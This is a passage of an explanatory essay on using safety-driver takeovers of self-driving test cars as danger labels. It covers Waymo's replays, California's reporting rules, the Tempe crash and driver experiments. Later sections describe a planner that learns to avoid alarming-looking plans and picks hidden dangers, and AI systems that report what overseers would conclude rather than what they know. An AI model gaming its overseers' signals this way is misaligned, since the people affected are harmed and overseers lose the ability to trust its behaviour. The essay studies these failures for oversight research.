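The count of 29 includes two cases where the operator took over but the car made contact anyway, and the replay without the takeover showed a somewhat worse collision. These two belong in a count of cases where harm would have followed without the takeover, but a count of cases where the takeover prevented contact would exclude them and come to 27.

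Defining harm as any contact also includes very minor events. In two of the simulated events, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into the side of a car that had already stopped. In another, a driver swerved in front of the Waymo and braked hard for no visible reason, and the cars touched at a relative speed of 1 mile per hour. Waymo put 16 of the 29 simulated events in category S0, 13 in S1, and none in S2 or higher. It expected an airbag to deploy in five of the S1 events.

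| Events counted as positive | Definition of harm | Cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 69 takeovers by drivers for safety | Contact or other unsafe behaviour | 69 | 100% |
| Google, 69 takeovers by drivers for safety | Contact | 13 | 19% |
| Google, all 341 reportable disengagements | Contact | at least 13 | at least 3.8% |
| Waymo, all disengagements in 2019 | Contact | 29 | under 0.1% |
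| Waymo, all disengagements in 2019 | S1 or worse | 13 | under 0.05% |
| Waymo, all disengagements in 2019 | Expected airbag deployment | 5 | under 0.02% |
| Waymo, all disengagements in 2019 | S2 or worse | 0 | 0% |

All of these figures can be correct. Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements relate to safety, so most of their total is events that Google had left out. The fall from 19% to under 0.1% therefore doesn't show that operators became worse at their job. Anyone who quotes a precision for takeover labels needs to say which disengagements they counted and how they define harm.

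Better software also lowers precision. Suppose operators take over in 1,000 situations, and the car would have hit something in 50 of them. An update then enables the car to avoid 40 of those 50 collisions. If operators keep taking over in the same situations, precision drops from 5% to 1%, even though the car is safer. Replaying the old takeovers with the new software would also change the labels of 40 of them.

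Even so, these takeovers may be strong evidence of danger, like those of the skilled overseer in the earlier example. If the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, the 6.1 million miles contain about 88 million ten-second stretches. There were 46 contacts, including both the simulated ones and those that happened with an operator aboard, or one in about 1.9 million stretches. The probability of a contact at a disengagement was at most one in 1,000, so it could be 1,900 times as high as in an average stretch. If there were really 290,000 disengagements, it would still be 190 times as high.

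Some of the contacts also weren't the Waymo's fault. In each of the five most severe simulated cases, another driver had broken a traffic rule. For example, a truck failed to stop at a stop sign, and a car turned left across the Waymo's path without the right of way. In four milder cases, someone tried to pass the Waymo on the right while it was turning right with its signal on. A model trained on the replayed contacts would therefore learn a lot about other people's bad driving, which is a real source of danger but not a fault in the car's policy.

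### What a replay can miss

The reported results use a single response for each road user. Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second brakes hard to a stop, and another car is following 12 metres behind at the same speed. If both can brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only by reacting within one second. If 20% of drivers would take longer, the chance of a collision is 20%, but a replay gives 0% with a fixed response time of 0.9 seconds and 100% with one of 1.1 seconds.

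This error does not average out over many cases. In 100 takeovers like this one, replays with the faster driver would show no contacts, although about 20 would have happened without the takeovers. Deterministic replays can therefore miss the danger that a cautious overseer worries about, a small chance that somebody else isn't paying attention. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some events with no contact in the replay might have ended in a crash if another driver had been distracted. They simulated a single response in each case for simplicity and transparency, and suggest assigning probabilities to outcomes as an improvement.

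Waymo wrote in its 2016 report that Google's older simulator could create thousands of variations on an event by changing when, how fast and at what angle the car and the other road users moved. The share of variations that end in contact estimates the danger if they occur as often in the simulation as they would in real traffic, but getting those frequencies right is the main difficulty.

Some replays also depend on an analyst's judgement about how a particular person would have reacted. Late one night, a driver came towards a Waymo car in the wrong lane. In the replay, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver would have done nothing to avoid the crash, because the circumstances suggested severe impairment or fatigue. That seems plausible, but the replay might have shown no collision if Waymo had used the usual model of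 human reactions.

The replays cover only a few seconds after the takeover. This makes people's reactions easier to model and limits how far the simulated car can stray from the route that the real car's sensors recorded. But a car that avoids a collision by stopping in a busy lane may create a new danger a minute later, and a short replay won't include it. Waymo also doesn't model second impacts, but this matters less because in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in similar conditions, no later impact was worse than the first.

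Waymo's operators also had good driving records and special training, and the company monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers. The results therefore don't apply directly to takeovers by commuters, who may react later and take control for other reasons.

A larger reason for caution is that Waymo was assessing itself. It produced the driving software, the simulator, the models of other people and the severity estimates, and one stated purpose of publishing was to increase public confidence. Waymo's overview of its safety methods (Waymo, 2020) lists replays after disengagements among its measures of software performance, and such measures feed into decisions about removing the operator. On the other hand, the company counted trivial contacts, which raised its total, and chose not to use newer software that would have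 improved its results.

Schwall and colleagues invited other researchers to review the events. Readers can use the published descriptions and diagrams to question particular assumptions, such as the one about the driver in the wrong lane, but not to rerun the software. An outside auditor with access to the software could start replays at moments when nobody took over and compare the simulated outcomes with what happened. This would test the simulator against known outcomes, though those moments would on average be easier than the ones when an operator intervened.

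### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year, and for over a decade these reports were the best-known public record of takeovers. The rule covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safe operation. According to text Waymo quoted in 2016, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wanted to ensure that companies "are not reporting each common or routine disengagement".

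Whether safe operation required a takeover depends on what the car would have done without one. Google could simulate this, but a company without a simulator had to rely on the driver's account or an engineer's opinion. Two companies could therefore follow the rule in good faith and report very different numbers.

Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements in 2016, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo drove over 95% of the miles but had only 124 of the disengagements, or one every 5,128 miles. The other eight together averaged at least one every 14 miles. Waymo's software was probably much better, but the reports can't show how much of the gap came from that and how much from the other companies having more cautious drivers or reading the rule more broadly.

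Even a single company's disengagement rate could mislead as a measure of safety. Waymo's fell from 0.80 per 1,000 miles to 0.20 in a year, but about 95% of the drop came from fewer faults that the car detected in itself. Disengagements that the system started fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while those that drivers started for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. Waymo also wrote that it was not trying to minimise disengagements during testing, since they helped it find problems.

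Companies later began testing without a safety driver in the vehicle, and these tests made up 12% of the 4,498,066 test miles driven in California from December 2023 to November 2024, according to DMV figures reported by the local news site SCVNews. Companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which is required for commercial service. A bill in the 2023–2024 session of the California Legislature would have extended the requirement to deployed vehicles, but they were still exempt when the California DMV announced the last annual reports in February 2026.

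The announcement gave no total for disengagements in that last reporting year, which ended in November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that criticises robotaxi companies, used the DMV's data to report figures for one developer, Nuro. Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. A year earlier it had 103 in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044. The group presented this as a sharp decline in performance. Nuro's software may have become worse, but the company may also have tested it in harder places or told its drivers to be more careful, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate without replays. The DMV warned against using the reports to compare companies.

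The DMV ended the disengagement reports through a broader revision of its rules, which it published for comment in April 2025. Manufacturers opposed expanding disengagement reporting. As California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains, they wanted to report failures of the driving system instead, to avoid spending resources on routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed and put the change into a revised text that December. The new regulations took effect on 28 April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

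The California DMV wrote in its final explanation that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. It accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, especially with a test driver aboard, and so are less closely related to safety than the alternatives. Waymo's replays support part of this argument, since fewer than one in 1,000 of its disengagements would have led to contact. But they also suggest that the state could have kept the reports and required companies to include replay results, as Google did voluntarily in 2015. The state would then have had to trust each company's simulator or find a way to audit it.

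The DMV also says that its old rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But the definition that Google and Waymo had quoted was written to exclude routine disengagements, and in 2020 Schwall and colleagues still described the state's definition as narrower than their own. Perhaps the DMV was describing what companies filed in practice, since a cautious legal department might report anything doubtful. If so, the weakness was in how companies applied the rule, and the DMV's argument against disengagements is partly an objection to reports that the rule did not require.

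Companies that test with a driver now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must give the time, place and cause in plain language. Companies that test driverless vehicles must report immobilisations instead. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers, set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting.

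Companies must also report hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. This definition does not depend on anyone's opinion, so the counts are easier to compare across companies. However, it applies only while the car is in autonomous mode, so a nervous driver who takes over before the car brakes prevents a reportable event that a relaxed driver would have let happen. The driver's threshold for taking over therefore still affects the counts, but less visibly than before, because companies no longer have to report a takeover unless the system had failed.

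## Danger that overseers miss or notice late

Even replaying every takeover won't reveal dangers that nobody reacted to, because each replay starts from a takeover. Suppose a test car passes a cyclist with 20 centimetres to spare while the safety driver is checking a mirror. The cyclist wobbles but stays upright, and nobody takes over. The log shows a few seconds of uninterrupted autonomous driving, so the developer's rule labels those seconds negative, and the model trains on dangerous driving marked as safe. A collision would have exposed the error, but most close calls end without one.

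A late takeover puts the label on the wrong moments. If the driver looks up and takes control one second after the car has passed a cyclist, a two-second window before the takeover covers the last second of the approach and one second of clear road. The earlier part of the approach, when the car could still have moved over, is still labeled negative.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from video of the operator, who was alone in the car.

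The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, which the software did not account for, and it classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path into the car's lane. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had designed the software to hold back braking for the first second of an emergency, so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms and the operator could take control. The software did not alert the operator when that second began. By the end of that second, it could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

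The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her steering switched off the autonomous mode, so a log would contain a takeover a fiftieth of a second before the car hit the woman. Two labelling rules would treat the preceding seconds like this:

| Seconds before impact | What was happening | Two-second window | Six-second window |
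|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar first detects the woman | negative | positive |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could see her | negative | positive |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle | negative | positive |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object | positive | positive |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency and holds back braking | positive | positive |
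| 0.2 | The alert sounds | positive | positive |

The two-second window labels more than half of the time between detection and impact as safe, including the moments when braking could have saved the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond. If such an operator had taken over 2.5 seconds before the projected impact, the window would have run from 4.5 to 2.5 seconds before it and would not have overlapped with the window from the real takeover. Two overseers can therefore produce positive labels for entirely different parts of the same scene.

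The six-second window does better here, but only because the operator reached for the wheel at the last instant. With slightly different timing, there might have been no takeover. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during autonomous driving. In 17 of 20 slight variations of the woman's path, slowing the car gave her enough time to get out of the way. If she had walked a little faster, she might have cleared the lane without any braking. The operator could then have looked up at an empty road and not taken over, and both rules would have labeled the whole approach negative.

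Engineers will study a fatal crash frame by frame and can label it by hand, but they are less likely to do this for the rest of the drive. The operator looked down towards her phone for almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving (34%). On the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. In a takeover log, all this looks like time when she was content with the car's driving. Uber's inward-facing camera recorded her gaze, although supervisors rarely reviewed such videos. A developer could use this kind of video to drop the seconds when nobody was watching the road, instead of labelling them negative.

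Uber also asked its operators to classify their takeovers on a tablet. They could press "Critical" after a potentially hazardous situation or "Autonomy" after a harmless one, which was usually odd behaviour by the car. This partly provides the record of intent that Gao and colleagues recommend. But the buttons appeared only after a takeover, so operators could not use them to label a danger they had missed.

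### Contacts with an operator aboard

A company can count missed dangers only when they end in a collision. Schwall and colleagues list 18 actual contacts in their Phoenix data. One involved a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and the other 17, all in 2019, happened with an operator aboard. The two contacts that followed a takeover are counted among the 29 simulated ones.

In 13 of the 17, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. Seven of these happened while the Waymo was stopped or slowing for traffic, four while it waited to turn right, and two while it drove at a steady speed. An operator can do very little about such collisions, since taking control of a car waiting at a red light does not stop the car behind it.

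In the other four, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into the side of a stationary Waymo, a car reversed into one at less than 3 miles per hour, another car changed lanes into one, and a driver ran a red light. In the last two cases, a quick operator might have braked or swerved in time, depending on when the other driver's mistake became visible.

Combined with the 29 simulated contacts, these counts allow a rough estimate of recall, the share of dangerous moments at which operators took over.

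| Contacts counted as missed | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts without a takeover | 17 | 29 / 46 = 63% |
| All except the 13 rear-end collisions | 4 | 29 / 33 = 88% |
| Only the lane change and the red light | 2 | 29 / 31 = 94% |

The last figure is the fairest to the operators because it leaves out collisions they could hardly have prevented. The first is more relevant for training a model to predict harm, because danger does not depend on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. In all 17 cases, the system kept control and contact followed, so a developer who uses only takeovers as labels would mark the period before each contact as negative. Adding the contacts as positive examples is easy and obviously worth doing.

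All three figures are probably too high because they leave out close calls that ended with neither a takeover nor a contact. They also depend on Waymo's replays being accurate for the 29.

The NTSB lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber. But in one case the Uber hit a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. The bollard wasn't moving, so both the software and the operator seem to have missed the danger. In another case, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. A log would show a takeover followed by a collision, as on El Camino Real, but here the operator probably had a good reason to take over.

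### Drivers who watch and still crash

Some overseers miss a danger while looking straight at it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 106 drivers supervise highly reliable automation in three experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analyzed two of those experiments, with 76 drivers, more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

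Each participant spent 30 minutes supervising an automated car as it followed another car around a test track at up to 70 km/h. The researchers had explained that the automation had limits and that the driver might need to act if there was an object in the lane. Participants who looked away too long or too often received reminders. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The automation did not brake or warn the driver, who had about three seconds to act.

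Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Some of them never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring 30 of the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel throughout did not lead to earlier responses or fewer crashes. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act.

Every run contained the same danger, because the car was certain to hit the object if the driver did nothing. If only takeovers that came in time counted as positive labels, 55 of the 76 runs would be positive. A model trained on these labels, with the same images from every run, would learn a probability of 0.72, even though a collision was certain without a takeover. Removing the moments when drivers looked away, as one could with the Tempe video, would not correct this, because these drivers were looking.

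Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They rated their trust after the event, so the experience may have affected their answers. Two members of the research team were also in the car, and some participants may have relaxed too much because they assumed that nobody would let them crash. I would not apply the 28% to professional safety drivers. But the experiments do show that a driver can be paying attention to a hazard without being alarmed by it, and that half an hour of good performance by the automation can be enough to cause this.

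An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Louw et al. (2016) used fog on a screen and side tasks to disengage 75 drivers from driving to different degrees, then asked them to attend to a developing event. The groups looked in different places at first, but these differences disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in how often they crashed. The drivers who crashed in the first critical event did have erratic eye movements, so gaze records may still be useful if developers examine the pattern of eye movements as well as their direction.

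A person can also lose track of the scene without meaning to. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) notes that people's minds tend to wander during monotonous supervision and that they then need time to regain awareness of their surroundings. A sudden failure may not give them that time. Some of this mind-wandering will look like attention in video of the driver's face.

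### Why the errors change as the system improves

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the share of dangers overseers miss varies. Better automation probably makes overseers worse at noticing when they are needed. They follow the traffic less closely, and because they trust the car more, they are slower to believe that it needs their help. This makes missed dangers harder for a developer to allow for than if the share were constant.

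Suppose the first version of some software creates 1,000 dangerous moments in a year of testing, and overseers take over in 95% of them. The next version creates only 100, but the overseers have relaxed and take over in 70%.

| | First version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Takeovers at those moments | 950 | 70 |
| Missed dangers | 50 | 30 |
| Share of dangers labelled negative | 5% | 30% |

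The number of missed dangers falls by 40%, but the number of dangers falls by 90%, so overseers miss a larger share of them in the second year. Pooling the two years hides this change, because only 80 of the 1,100 dangers (7%) have the wrong label overall. The higher error rate matters because the newer data are the most similar to what the finished model will encounter.

Recall can fall even if overseers stay equally alert. Zhao and colleagues point out that a human's chance of stepping in successfully depends on which failures the software still makes, and these change with each version. The remaining failures may well become harder to catch, because engineers learn about many failures from takeovers and so tend to fix the ones that people notice.

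For example, a car might have 100 failures that are easy to spot and 20 that are hard to spot. If overseers catch 99% of the easy failures and half of the hard ones, overall recall is 91%. If engineers then remove 90 of the easy failures and none of the hard ones, recall drops to 66%, even though the overseers are as careful as before.

The same argument applies to needless takeovers, but the effect may be the opposite. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes over because he doubts that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern. He will do this less as he comes to trust the car. The positive labels may therefore become more accurate while the negative ones become less accurate, and a single estimate of label noise would not show either change.

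Zhao and colleagues argue for this effect but do not measure it or estimate its size. The general claim behind it has good support. In its Tempe report, the NTSB cites studies from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and concludes that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. It is less clear how much the rarity of failures affects paid safety drivers on short shifts, who know that their job is to expect them.

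*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) studied non-professional drivers in a simulator, using automation that let them do other things until it needed them. Participants watched the road more and took over more often on a high-risk drive than on a low-risk one, so their supervision did respond to danger. When the automation failed, their trust dropped immediately but later recovered completely. If safety drivers react similarly, one bad failure will improve the labels only temporarily.

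A change in company policy can suddenly change the recall of takeover labels. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the Tempe crash, Uber went from two safety drivers per car to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. A dataset covering all three periods would contain three standards of supervision under one label. Anyone who trains on such data should at least record how many people were in the car and how they were monitored.

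Uber told the NTSB that a later version of its software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact in Tempe and would have avoided the woman. If that is right, labelling the car's approach positive is correct for the old software but wrong for the new version.

### How late a takeover is

The delay before a takeover depends a lot on whether something prompts the person to act. Google's test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond when they had to take control, according to the company's 2015 disengagement report. That figure is useful for disengagements that begin with an alert, because the log records when the alert sounded. Without an alert, the log doesn't show when the driver noticed the trouble or should have noticed it.

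About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, an alert told the operator that the autonomous mode was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. This is much slower than Google's average, but her response to a single alert on a quiet stretch of road is little evidence of how she would respond in an emergency. In the crash, she began to steer almost 3.9 seconds after an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian. She began steering 0.18 seconds after the alert sounded, but this doesn't measure her response to the alert because she had already looked up before it.

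Pipkorn and colleagues note that most evidence on how drivers respond after a period of automation comes from systems that alert them. To study unprompted responses, they used video and vehicle data to identify when each driver first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel, steered, and braked. Drivers who crashed and drivers with high trust were generally later at every step. A stationary dummy car surprised drivers earlier than a garbage bag did, but they started steering at about the same time for both. The delay between noticing and acting can vary with the type of hazard as well as with the person.

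The first moments after a takeover may also be a poor example for a robot to copy. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people steered less steadily after taking over from automatic steering. One explanation is that automatic steering interrupts the normal link between drivers' eyes and hands, in which the eyes guide the hands.

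A common remedy for delay is backdating. The developer estimates a delay of *d* seconds and treats a takeover logged at time *t* as if it had started earlier:

estimated start = t − d

If *d* is 2 seconds, a takeover logged at 30 seconds counts as starting at 28. For a warning model, the positive label begins earlier. For a policy that copies corrections, the developer pairs the human's action with the situation two seconds before it, so the policy learns to brake while there is still room. This assumes the later action would also have been right in the earlier situation, which is more plausible for gentle braking than for a swerve. Sa and colleagues' detector used 1.5 seconds, and the Porsche researchers moved drivers' speed corrections up to three seconds earlier.

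The marker-insertion experiment gives some evidence that earlier labels help, because only the gate trained on the steps before takeovers ever switched on without human help. The success of Sa and colleagues' detector is also consistent with this, but backdating was only one part of their system, so its contribution is hard to judge.

RLIF does not need an estimate of *d*, because its penalty passes back to earlier actions. At ten steps per second, a penalty that shrinks by 1% per step halves in about seven seconds. An action several seconds before a slow overseer's takeover can therefore still receive much of the penalty, if the algorithm has enough data to connect the two.

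A fixed shift can be badly wrong in individual cases. Backdating the Tempe takeover by 1.5 seconds puts its start 1.52 seconds before the impact, and backdating it by 3 seconds puts it 3.02 seconds before. An attentive driver could have seen the woman earlier than either. A shift of 4 seconds would be about right for that crash, but for an overseer who reacts within a second, it would label three seconds of ordinary driving as the start of trouble.

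It may also be unclear which moment the developer should try to recover. In the test-track experiments, the object first became visible as the test car came over a crest, 11 seconds before the car would have reached it. The car in front then hid the object again, began to change lanes 3.5 seconds before the test car would have reached the object, and fully revealed it a second later. A driver who steered one second before reaching the object had a delay of 10, 2.5 or 1.5 seconds, depending on which moment counts as the start.

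A developer with video of the driver could use the first sign of surprise to estimate a separate delay for each takeover. This should work better than shifting every takeover by the same amount, but Pipkorn and colleagues had to code the surprise reactions by hand. The first sign of surprise also marks when the driver noticed the hazard, which may be well after a more attentive person would have. The method doesn't help with drivers who hit the bag without touching the wheel, because they never took over.

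## What a predictor learns where danger and alarm differ

Overseers miss some dangers and take over in many harmless scenes, and a model trained on takeovers learns from both kinds of error. For example, suppose a log covers 10,000 moments, and the overseer takes over exactly when a scene looks alarming.

| Type of moment | Number | Takeover | Harm if the system keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and looks it | 20 | yes | yes |
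| Dangerous but looks calm | 5 | no | yes |
| Harmless but looks alarming | 200 | yes | no |
| Harmless and looks calm | 9,775 | no | no |

A predictor that fits these labels perfectly flags the 220 moments with a takeover. Only 20 of them are dangerous, so its precision for danger is 9%. It catches 20 of the 25 dangerous moments, a recall of 80%.

A perfect danger predictor flags only the 25 dangerous moments. Scored against the takeovers, it makes 205 errors, 5 on dangers that look calm and 200 on harmless scenes that look alarming. A predictor that never raised an alert would make 220 errors, so the perfect danger predictor scores only slightly better.

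Training also penalises the danger predictor heavily. Suppose each predictor outputs 0.99 for the moments it flags and 0.01 for the rest. With the cross-entropy loss that LaND uses, each right answer adds about 0.01 and each wrong one about 4.6. The total is about 100 for the alarm predictor and 1,040 for the danger predictor. Training lowers this loss, so it favours predicting alarm wherever the model can tell the scenes where danger and alarm differ from the others.

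Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general rule for faulty yes-or-no labels, which for takeovers becomes:

P(takeover | inputs) = P(danger | inputs) + P(needless takeover | inputs) − P(missed danger | inputs)

Averaged over the example, this is 0.25% + 2% − 0.05% = 2.2%, the share of moments with a takeover. Ten times as many moments would make the estimate more precise, but it would still estimate the rate of takeovers instead of the rate of danger.

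### If danger and alarm always agree in the data

If we delete the 205 moments on which the two predictors disagree, the overseer takes over in the remaining 9,795 exactly when there is danger. Both predictors fit these moments perfectly, so the training loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) deliberately creates this situation with photographs of birds. In the altered training set, every waterbird appears in front of water and every land bird in front of land, so a classifier that uses only the background does as well as one that uses the bird. The method finds classifiers that fit the training set equally well but make different predictions on other photographs. To do this, it needs extra photographs that break the pattern, though they can be unlabelled.

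Without such examples, the outcome depends on which rule is easier to learn from the inputs. A model can rely heavily on an easy rule even when the labels are correct and some examples contradict it. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that standard training gave only 57.3% accuracy on the worst group of images in the usual version of the bird dataset, where the background matches the bird in most images but not all.

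A model can learn to predict alarm. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) used 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people to estimate how felt risk rises and falls during an encounter, and a neural network could predict that felt risk from the vehicles' motion. *Visceral Machines* (2018) trained a network on driving-simulator video to predict changes in a driver's pulse, which reflect stress. Danger may be harder to predict because it also depends on what the software would do next. But a model that receives the car's planned path has good information about that and none about how nervous the driver is, so danger could be easier for it to learn.

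Experiments on language models have also had mixed results. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes how Mallen and Belrose trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, only on questions without "Bob". The probe could still recover the correct answer on the "Bob" questions, where the model's own output was wrong. In this experiment, training only on cases where the model's output agreed with the correct answer produced something close to a direct reporter.

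*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested techniques on datasets in which some other feature stands out more than truth does. None of the techniques performed reliably, including training on easy questions and testing on hard ones. People's beliefs could be such a feature. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people of a given era believed was nearly unrelated to a probe for truth. A language model can therefore represent the two separately, and a reporter could learn to read either.

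*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee that the AI reports what it knows rather than what its human operator would conclude, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem makes part of the argument of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" precise. In one of the paper's examples, a drone sends its operator camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The operator can see the lidar points but cannot interpret them, so the drone's AI may know the shape of an object when she does not. If she gives feedback only where her judgement is correct, an AI that reports what it knows receives the same feedback as one that reports what she would conclude. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce an AI that reports the operator's conclusions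 instead of its own knowledge.

Perfect agreement between danger and alarm is mostly theoretical for takeovers on public roads. Waymo's replays suggest that the two often differ in a log like Waymo's, so a model with suitable inputs would learn to predict alarm from it. Danger and alarm agree much more closely in LaND's log.

### Inputs, model capacity and label noise

A model can predict an overseer's alarm only from the inputs it has. Suppose that in 100 of the 200 harmless but alarming moments, the overseer was reacting to something in her mirror, and the model has only a front camera. The model can't distinguish these moments from the calm ones, so it gives them all a takeover probability of about 1%, too low for an alert. It now flags 120 moments, 20 of them dangerous, so precision for danger rises from 9% to 17% while recall stays at 80%. Removing the mirror view therefore improves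 the model's predictions of danger, even though it makes its predictions of takeovers worse. The result would be different if some of the real dangers had also been visible only in the mirror.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive a general version of this for a simple kind of model, a linear one trained to minimise squared error. In the main case they study, the error of a model trained on a supervisor's labels is

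model's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

where *A* is the error the model would make even with perfect labels, *e* is the supervisor's error and *Pe* is the part of it that the model can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error drops out. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases, but the trained model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Two overseers who are wrong equally often could therefore be very different as sources of labels.

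A predictor given video of the driver could very easily learn to predict her takeovers instead of danger, because her hands move towards the wheel just before she takes over. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong language models trained on the labels of weaker ones, tested an extreme version of this by adding the weak model's answer to every question, so the strong model could copy it. The strong model then made up about 0.2% of the gap between its weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% ordinarily. A developer who wants to predict danger therefore probably shouldn't give the predictor video of the driver.

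Label noise matters less if it is random. If the overseer also took over by accident in 1% of the calm moments, the model would learn a 1% probability there and still raise no alert. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared three kinds of error in the labels for a set of science questions:

| Errors in the labels | What the trained model did |
|---|---|
| Errors the model could imitate perfectly | Hardly improved on the labels and copied many of the errors |
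| The same number of errors, placed at random | Became much more accurate than the labels |
| Errors it could imitate, plus random ones | Removed most of the random errors but kept the others |

The last row is probably the best guide to takeovers. Averaging over many drivers should remove errors particular to one driver, but not the tendency of most drivers to brake for a plastic bag. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) makes the same distinction for text. Models tolerated a lot of uniform noise, but human labelling errors depend on the text, so a model can learn them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five people labelled examples for a task that the model did better than they did. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 53.8% correct, and prompting the model with them did not bring out its full ability.

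The effect of model size is less clear. To fit all 10,000 labels in the example, a model must separate the four types of moment. A small model might learn only a crude rule such as "something is close", while a larger one could learn exactly what frightens people. Yet in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the largest models copied their supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did. The researchers warn against relying on this result, because the supervisors were small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people.

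A developer also cannot count on a large model to ignore rare errors. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that image classifiers could pick up an artificial pattern from one to three examples in a training set of at least 50,000. If the five hidden dangers in the log shared a distinctive cue, their five negative labels might be enough to teach a model that the cue means safety.

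### A planner that avoids predicted takeovers

These errors become more serious when a planner uses the predictor to choose what to do. Suppose a planner, like LaND's, picks the plan with the lowest predicted probability of a takeover. A car has two ways past some roadworks, with invented numbers:

| Plan | Predicted takeover probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use a clear lane with black ice that the car's sensors detect but the driver cannot see | 1% | 5% |
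| Drive slowly past a row of plastic cones with 10 centimetres to spare | 40% | 0.01% |

The planner chooses the ice. Over 1,000 such choices, the result is about 10 takeovers and 50 harmful events. Choosing the cones would have led to 400 takeovers and, on average, 0.1 harmful events. A developer who measured progress by takeovers would report a 97.5% reduction. This happens because the planner's objective has a term for what worries the driver and none for ice, so it requires no deception by the planner.

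Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of this problem for systems trained on people's preferences between different runs. If people see only part of what happened, the system learns to maximise how good a run looks to them. The overestimation error of a run is

max(0, how good it looks − how good it is)

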